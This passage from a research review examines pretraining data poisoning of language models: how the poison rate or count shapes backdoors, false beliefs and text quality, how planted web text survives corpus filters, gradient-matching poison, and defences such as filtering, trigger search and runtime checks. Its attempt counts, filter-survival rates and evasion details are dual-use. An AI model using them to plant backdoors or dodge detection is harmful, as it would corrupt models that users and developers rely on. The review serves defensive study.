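The vaccine experiment used one corpus size, so the number of poisoned articles and their share of the corpus always changed together. It therefore cannot show whether 2,000 poisoned articles would have the same effect in a corpus of a trillion tokens. The team also did not vary the number of accurate articles about vaccines, which may matter more than the size of the corpus.

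In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) directly varied the balance of true and false statements, though in models that were already trained. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. Some statements were true and the rest gave a plausible wrong answer. The added training data contained no unrelated text, so the share of poison here is the share of false statements among all statements about these facts.

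| Share of false statements | Answers that matched the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 to 9% |
| 50% | 27 to 33% |
| 90 or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of answers that matched neither the true nor the false version mostly stayed between 25% and 35%. The models were replacing one answer with the other and showed little sign of growing uncertainty. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the models still generally gave more true answers than false ones, perhaps because they had already learned the truth during the original pretraining.

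Counting true and false statements does not fully explain the results, however. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although the original corpus presumably contained far more support for the common facts. The change also tended to come abruptly after a long period of stability. Because more false statements meant fewer true ones, the experiment does not separate the effect of their balance from the effect of the number of false statements. A corpus made up entirely of these true and false statements is also very unlike pretraining data, where unrelated text separates them.

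### How text quality falls as the poisoning rate rises

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), Halder, Dey and Pehlevan studied how poisoning affects text in general. They trained OLMo-type models from scratch and compared each with a matched clean model. The main experiments cover four model sizes, but the appendix lists five: 135, 388, 490 and 774 million and 1.29 billion parameters. Training ran for 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens.

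The poison consisted of chats in which a trigger leads to gibberish or French. But the team measured perplexity on clean text without the trigger, which tests for harm to ordinary use. The trigger may have limited that harm, because a model can learn to produce the strange text only when the trigger is present. Gibberish without a trigger could do more damage at the same poisoning rate.

The measure is the relative increase in perplexity:

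Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

A Δ of 0.02 means that the poisoned model's perplexity is 2% higher. The team found that Δ roughly follows a power law in the poisoning rate ε:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

C sets the overall size of the damage, and the exponent a sets how quickly it grows with the rate. The fitted exponents are generally not whole numbers. They start near 1, then rise during training in the larger models and fall in the smaller ones. At the end of training, both C and a are higher in larger models. The largest model trained for about twice as long as the team's formula for training length prescribes, so its higher values may not come from size alone.

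The table compares an exponent of a = 1.14, which follows from the team's theory and one of its measurements, with exponents of 1 and 2, assuming that C stays the same. The last column applies each exponent to Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest compute-optimal corpora.

| Exponent | Damage after doubling the rate | Damage after cutting the rate to a tenth | Damage from the same poisoned documents in a corpus 21.7 times as large |
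|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1/10 | 1/22 |
| 1.14 | 2.2 times | 1/14 | 1/33 |
| 2 | 4 times | 1/100 | 1/471 |

Clean text would thus strongly dilute this kind of harm, whereas it barely affected the gibberish backdoor. The law also fits the finding that a poison rate of 0.1% left the benchmark scores of Hu's agents unchanged, since damage at such a low rate should be tiny. Halder's team used higher rates than backdoor studies do so that the effect would be large enough to measure.

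A formula fitted to small models may not hold for large ones. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* reports on more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, trained on 23 versions of a corpus. Filtering, removing duplicates and rewriting text changed the coefficients and exponents of the scaling laws. The ranking of the versions by quality depended on model size and computing budget. Damage from poison could also change with scale in ways that a single exponent does not capture.

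### Why a smooth loss implies an exponent of 2

Non-integer exponents are surprising because the simplest theory predicts exactly 2. Suppose that a model has one parameter, θ. The loss on clean text is ½hθ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and h measures how steeply it curves. The loss on poisoned text is ½h(θ − m)², which is lowest at θ = m. Training on a mixture minimises

(1 − ε) × ½hθ² + ε × ½h(θ − m)²

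The exponent then follows in three steps:

1. The slope of this mixed loss is h(θ − εm), so the minimum is at θ = εm. The poison has moved the parameter by an amount proportional to ε.
2. At the new minimum, the loss on clean text has risen by ½h(εm)², or ½hm²ε².
3. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so for small changes Δ is nearly equal to the rise in loss. Δ is therefore proportional to ε².

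The square appears because a smooth curve is flat at its lowest point. A small step away from the minimum barely raises the curve's value, and a step twice as long raises it four times as much.

Halder's team proves the same for models with any number of parameters, provided that the losses are analytic (a power series describes them exactly near the minimum) and the minimum curves upwards in every direction. Δ then contains only whole-number powers of ε, and the first power drops out because the clean loss has no slope at its minimum. A model that meets these conditions therefore cannot produce an exponent of 1.14.

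Real training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The loss on clean text then still has a slope, so a small shift in the parameters changes it proportionally, which adds a linear term in ε. The sum of the linear and quadratic terms is easily mistaken for a power law with a fractional exponent. For example, ε + 4.4ε² grows by a factor of 13.8 between poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, as does a power law with an exponent of 1.14. The team argues that a linear term cannot explain the exponents of its larger models. Measurements over a wider range of rates could test this, because a true power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, while the sum curves upwards.

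### How heavy-tailed data can produce other exponents

The team's explanation relies on rare examples that contain much of the information. In heavy-tailed data, extreme values are uncommon but not negligible. The probability that a value exceeds u falls only as a power of u, u^(−q), so a smaller q makes extreme values more common.

Imagine estimating the average of such data when a fraction ε is poison. To limit the influence of the poison, the estimator cuts every value down to a maximum of τ. This causes two errors:

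- Cutting real extreme values makes the estimate too low, by about τ^(−(q−1)). A higher maximum reduces this error.
- Each poisoned value can be as large as τ, so the poison shifts the average by about ετ. A higher maximum increases this error.

The best maximum balances the two, which happens when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/q). The total error is then proportional to ε^(1−1/q). The loss grows with the square of the error, so

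a = 2 − 2/q

With q = 2 the exponent is 1, and with q = 4 it is 1.5. As extreme values become rarer, q grows and the exponent approaches 2. If the maximum did not change with the amount of poison, the simple argument for an exponent of 2 would apply again.

Language models are trained without such a maximum, but Halder's team proposes that limited training time has a similar effect. A model learns quickly along directions in parameter space where the loss curves steeply and slowly along nearly flat ones, so stopping at a given time leaves the flat directions largely unlearned. With longer training, the model learns more along the flat directions, but the poison also has more time to act on them.

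For this to produce a fractional exponent, nearly flat directions have to be common enough. The team measured the curvature of a model with 168 million parameters that had trained on 3 billion tokens. The share of directions with a curvature below x fell roughly as x^0.33 as x approached zero, which is a heavy tail of flat directions. With neutral values for the quantities that the team did not measure, the theory gives

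a = 2 − 2/(2 + 0.33) ≈ 1.14

This is the exponent in the worked example. The formula gives a value between 1 and 2 for any positive tail exponent, so a measured value in that range only weakly supports the formula.

A more serious weakness in the link to the experiments is that the fractional exponent describes runs that each stop at a special time, which is later when there is less poison, but the team compared models at equal training times. For a fixed time, its formula reduces to a term in ε plus a term in ε². On logarithmic axes, that sum has a slope between 1 and 2 whatever the curvature, so it does not produce a true fractional power or a slope below 1. The team presents the connection to language models as a hypothesis, and it seems less well supported than the mathematics of the simpler system.

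In that simpler system, a form of linear regression, the exponent 2 − 2/q holds when every direction receives plenty of clean data. When each direction receives only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can dominate a direction. The poisoning rate then determines how many directions are hit, while the damage to each stays large, and the exponent becomes q/(q + 2). For q = 2 that is 0.5 instead of 1, so cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth would reduce the damage only to about a third. Simulations matched both exponents. If language models behave similarly, damage at very low poisoning rates could be greater than the fitted law suggests, and subjects with little clean text would be affected most.

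### Whether count, rate or balance matters

Whether the poison count or the poisoning rate is the more useful measure of untriggered poison depends on how much clean text counteracts it. The count better predicts a backdoor's success because almost no clean text trains the model against a rule about a rare trigger. When poison lowers text quality in general, nearly all clean text counteracts it by training the model to predict ordinary prose, so the damage should depend, at least roughly, on the rate. Halder's experiments are consistent with this but cannot separate the effect of the rate from that of the count, because both rose together.

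The number of false documents needed to teach a model a false belief probably depends on how often clean documents cover the subject. For a widely known fact, a larger corpus contains more clean documents that contradict the poison, just as it contains more clean uses of a trigger that also occurs in ordinary text. If the model learns whichever version appears more often, the number of false documents needed grows in proportion to the corpus, so the attacker has to poison a fixed fraction of it. For a new product or an obscure person that no clean document mentions, a fixed number might be enough at any corpus size.

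The vaccine result fits this idea loosely. The 2,000 false articles were probably a small minority of the text about vaccines in The Pile, and they caused a small increase in harmful passages. But no published experiment with models trained from scratch has independently varied the numbers of true, false and unrelated documents.

A small suite could use invented facts, so that the researchers control every mention, to test whether the balance of true and false documents matters more than the poisoning rate. They would first add unrelated text while keeping the true and false documents fixed, then replace some unrelated text with true documents while keeping the corpus size and the false documents fixed. If the balance matters more, adding unrelated text would have little effect on the false belief, while adding true documents would weaken it. If the poisoning rate matters more, adding unrelated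 text alone would weaken it.

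## How poison reaches a training corpus and what defenders can do

In all the suites, the researchers added the poison to the corpus themselves. An outside attacker has to get it there through the public web. Most web text never reaches a training corpus because crawlers miss it, text extraction drops it, or a filter removes the page.

### How much planted text gets through

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the periodic snapshots that developers train on. If a malicious edit is in place when Wikipedia copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even after volunteers reverse it. The team based the estimate on 18 months of public records and made no edits.

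The 6.5% figure is the average chance that a single malicious edit ends up in a snapshot, so an attacker would have to edit every article to alter 6.5% of them. The estimate does not account for rate limits and bans, which would prevent editing on that scale. It also assumes only one attempt per article, so it is too low for an attacker who can repeatedly edit a few chosen articles. At this success rate, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,800 edits.

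Zhang and colleagues used the estimate to argue that a poisoning rate of 0.1% was realistic. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the original OLMo corpus, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison nearly 0.3% of the corpus. Newer corpora rely much more on ordinary web pages. In Dolma 3, a later corpus from the OLMo project, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied ordinary web pages instead.

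Graf's team searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open corpora, for pages that display text from visitors. In their own copies of these pages, they replaced some of that text with short poisoned passages, then ran the copies through Dolma 3's extraction and filtering tools.

| Stage | Share that passes | Left from a million crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page displays text from visitors | 3.4% | 34,000 |
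| Extracted text includes the planted passage | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

About 0.13% of attempts on random pages would succeed, so 250 poisoned documents would take about 187,000 attempts. Most would fail because the page displays no text from visitors. On pages that display visitors' text, the success rate is about 3.9%, and 250 documents would take about 6,300 attempts.

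Other features of the study make the attack look easier than it is. The team detected visitors' text on a page, but this does not prove that the site would accept a new post from an automated account. The planted passages averaged only 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for the documents used by Souly and colleagues. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, it would take about 8,400 such passages to match 250 of those documents. The survival figures come from one open pipeline, and commercial developers may filter differently.

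### What the surviving text does to a model

Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison favoured one brand over a competitor in each of three comparisons. Because larger models were trained on larger corpora, some runs had nearly the same amount of poison at very different poisoning rates.

| Parameters | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference for the planted brand after pretraining |
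|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | about 260,000 | 9.5 percentage points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | about 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | about 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | about 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

In both pairs, the effect depends much more on the amount of poison than on its share of the corpus. This suggests that a nearly constant amount may also be enough to plant some preferences, which have no trigger. But model size also changed, so the larger model's faster learning could have offset the extra clean text.

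Most of the effect disappeared after supervised fine-tuning, especially in larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the rise fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. Each comparison used only 20 held-out pairs of answers, so a difference of two or three points could be chance.

### What a fixed count demands of a filter

If an attacker plants k documents and a filter catches a share r of them, the number left is

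k(1 − r)

The table shows what share of the poisoned documents a filter must remove to leave 250, which were enough for the gibberish backdoor, or 100, which were too few.

| Documents planted | To leave 250 | To leave 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents forces an attacker to plant 100 times as many to get the same number through. This makes the attack harder, but an attacker who can automate the work may still succeed. When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger corpus gives no extra protection, so Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all of them.

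Dolma 3's filters removed 94.5% of the pages whose extracted text contained Graf's poison. About 550 of 10,000 such pages would remain, and a further filter would have to catch 82% of those to leave 100. But Dolma 3's filters also removed 92.8% of similar pages with their original text, so they removed the poisoned pages mostly because of page quality rather than the poison.

The formula gives an average, and the actual result could be much worse. Documents that one attacker writes in one style tend to pass or fail a filter together, so the filter may catch nearly all of one campaign and almost none of the next. Two filters that each catch 90% of poisoned documents together leave 1% only if their misses are independent.

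One advantage developers have is that they can tolerate losing clean text. A filter that wrongly discards 1% of a 260-billion-token corpus removes 2.6 billion tokens, and nobody has to inspect them. The losses are uneven, though, and Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that rule-based filters can remove text by and about marginalised groups.

A corpus may also be unsafe with only 100 poisoned documents left in it. Souly's team trained 24 models with 100 poisoned documents each, and none acquired a reliable backdoor. If every run had the same chance of producing one, that result would be compatible with a chance of up to about 12%. All 24 runs used the same behaviour and the same kind of document, so fewer but longer documents might work. In fine-tuning, fewer than 100 examples were enough for some simple behaviours. Developers also often repeat trusted sources such as Wikipedia during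 training, so a model may see one poisoned article several times.

### Filtering, deduplication and rewriting

How well a filter works depends on what the poison looks like. Zhang's team expects perplexity filters to catch some gibberish and toxicity filters to catch some harmful dialogues, but expects plain English poison, such as product recommendations, to pass most filters. The prose poison that worked best in Hu's agents is even harder to recognise, because it reads like ordinary technical documentation. These are predictions, since neither team ran its poison through a developer's filters.

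Deduplication made no difference in Graf's study because the tool compared whole documents, and two pages with the same planted passage still differ in most of their text. Deduplication would probably not help against Souly's poison either, because every document had a different opening and different gibberish. It could work better against campaigns that reuse the same text. Graf's team used only 40 different poisoned texts to train each model, so the models in the table above must have seen each text more than 100 times. A tool that removes repeated passages within pages might have removed most of those copies.

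Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed the gibberish and prompt-repeating poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about brands. A rewriter that preserves a page's meaning will usually preserve its false claims too.

### Poison that does not contain the target behaviour

Searching a corpus for the behaviour a developer fears, such as a harmful command, can miss poison. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025; published at ICLR 2026) taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt without including the pair in the training data.

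The method works by matching gradients:

1. The team chooses a secret prompt and response made of random tokens.
2. Using a clean model of their own, they calculate the gradient that training on this pair would produce.
3. They adjust a different text until its gradient points in nearly the same direction.
4. They add many such texts to the dataset, and training on them moves a new model towards the secret response.

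This worked in models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens. Less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. For the largest model, that is under 500,000 tokens, about as many as in Souly's 250 documents. Benchmark scores did not noticeably change. Although the secret was absent as a complete sequence, the sample of poison in the paper repeats several words from it.

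The poisoned texts in *Winter Soldier* looked incoherent, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality, so a developer who used it would have removed them. The paper still shows that searching for the target behaviour is not enough to find poison. Fluent poison of this kind would be much harder to filter out.

Bouaziz and colleagues designed the method for dataset owners who want to know whether someone trained a model on their data. The owner gives the model the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response are among its top predictions. If the owner checks the top 20 predictions from a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that wasn't trained on the data has a 20/49,136 chance, or 0.04%, of matching each token. With 20 secret tokens in total, four matches would happen by chance about once in 7.5 billion tests. For their largest model, the probability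 of getting the observed result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

A positive test gives the owner strong evidence. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the developer may have filtered out the marked texts. The owner has to add the marked texts before releasing the dataset and needs to know the developer's tokenizer. The team did not test whether the secret survives post-training.

### Tracking sources

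A developer can consider where each document came from and who could have changed it, instead of judging it by its content. Graf's team suggests removing visitors' text during extraction, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find recent additions, but they tested none of these. Removing visitors' text would block the route they studied, but it would also discard genuine discussions.

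A developer who relied only on trusted sites would have to reject Common Crawl, which supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3. Even trusted sites can contain untrusted text, as Wikipedia does.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two more specific protections. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold back new edits until moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones. Publishers of datasets that consist of links could supply a cryptographic hash of each linked file, a short code that changes if the file does. Users could reject any file that no longer matches its hash. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks.

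Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million image links, the team found that some 175 million images had changed within months, mostly for innocent reasons as far as they could tell. Hash checks also miss any poison that was there when the publisher collected the file, because a matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since then.

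### Treating or searching the finished model

Further training on clean data is the simplest treatment, but results from the suites give little reason to rely on it. The backdoor in Pythia faded only slowly, and the strongest one in Hu's agents survived three stages of post-training. Training against the planted behaviour works better, but a developer has to know or guess that behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a promising alternative, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training. It improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

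Several methods search for the trigger. According to the same analysis, a Microsoft scanner tries to extract memorised poison from a model, then looks for strings that recur in the output. For backdoors with a fixed output, it identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner might also work less well on sparse pretraining poison, because a model trained once on each of 250 different poisoned documents may learn the rule without memorising any of them.

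*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for triggers in a model's parameters without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, it ranked a token from the trigger first out of the whole vocabulary. It failed on models trained with an extra penalty to hide the trigger, but an attacker who can only plant documents could not add such a penalty. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases related to a trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. These phrases could still help a developer search the training corpus for similar ones.

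Much of the work on backdoor detection, including Khilar's, tested only backdoors added in fine-tuning. Tests on models poisoned in pretraining are rare. The main public test cases are the *Gaperon* models, which switch from English to French or German after a trigger.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French backdoor through the 8-billion-parameter version. They trained simple classifiers to recognise French in the model's internal activity at each layer. On triggered prompts, the classifiers detected English through most of the middle and late layers, and French only at the very end. A detector that checks the model's internal activity for signs of the planted output could therefore miss the backdoor. Corrupting the activity at the last token of the prompt blocked the backdoor completely, but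 also damaged the model's normal abilities.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied the same kind of backdoor in models with about 1 and 8 billion parameters and found internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Suppressing a feature that detects the trigger did not always stop the behaviour, but suppressing certain other features did. Both teams already knew the triggers, so their results show how such backdoors work but not that a defender could find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a successful blind search for a trigger planted in pretraining.

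### Checking actions before they run

Hu and colleagues recommend checking each of an agent's commands before the computer runs it. A developer can restrict what the agent may access, run it in an isolated environment, require human approval for risky commands, or have a classifier screen them. None of these requires knowing the trigger. That matters most when the trigger is ordinary text, which a developer cannot remove from requests without making the agent less useful.

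Such a check can also miss malicious commands, but its failures are less dangerous than those of a data filter. A check that stops 99% of malicious commands stops 99 on average for each one it misses, and every stopped command is a warning that something is wrong with the model. A data filter that removes 99% of the poison provides no such warning unless someone examines what it removed.

Hu's team did not report how well these measures work on their agents. Pallakonda and colleagues applied runtime checks to agents backdoored to steal credentials, but they planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. Such checks are better suited to conspicuous behaviour, such as downloading and running an unknown program, than to a subtle flaw in otherwise useful code, which may look like an honest mistake. To catch false claims, a developer would have to check the text itself, as the NYU Langone team did using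 its database of medical facts.

### Planting harmless test backdoors

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) described how vulnerable language models are to poisoning as poorly understood. Zhang and colleagues credit that paper and an earlier report on Google's PaLM 2 for their proposal to plant harmless backdoors in large training runs.

In such a test, a developer could, for example, add four triggers to a 15-trillion-token run, using 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 documents respectively. If the documents were as long as those Souly's team used, together they would make up only about 0.00024% of the corpus. The results would show, as small suites cannot, whether the required number of documents grows with the corpus and whether a backdoor planted with barely enough documents survives commercial post-training. Other teams could then try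 to find the triggers, and the developer could check their answers.

*Gaperon* comes closest to this so far, but it used a single dose for each trigger and had no commercial post-training. Kulumba's team chose it partly because its backdoor is harmless, citing evidence that training a model on harmful triggered behaviour can also worsen its behaviour without the trigger.

Testing with harmless backdoors has drawbacks too. Safety training discourages dangerous answers but not a switch of language, so a test backdoor that switches the language may survive when a harmful one would not. A trigger that makes a commercial model write gibberish would let anyone who learned it disrupt products built on that model. Developers could keep the triggers secret and share them only with outside evaluators, but then other researchers could not check the results. A published trigger could also spread across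 the web and contaminate later corpora.

### Whether to publish research on poisoning

Souly's team acknowledged that their paper might encourage attacks. They justified publishing it by noting that the attack was already known, that they released no code or data, and that they had not shown the attack survives realistic post-training. They also argued that defenders benefit more, because an attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason.

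That argument depends on defenders being able to find the poison once they look. Nobody has yet shown that they can find triggers planted in pretraining. Poison in an archived snapshot can stay there for years, and removing its effect from a model may require retraining. Another of the team's reasons has also weakened, because Hu's team has now published a pretraining backdoor that survives agent training, along with the code.

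Still, publishing this research has helped defenders in some ways. Carlini's team told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the weaknesses, and most added protections. Hu's results show developers that filters for suspicious chat transcripts would miss poison written as prose, which is more effective. Openness about data is harder to judge. Graf and colleagues note that projects such as OLMo publish their sources and filters, so an attacker can test poison against the filters in advance. But the same openness lets outside researchers measure how much poison gets through and search the corpus for it.
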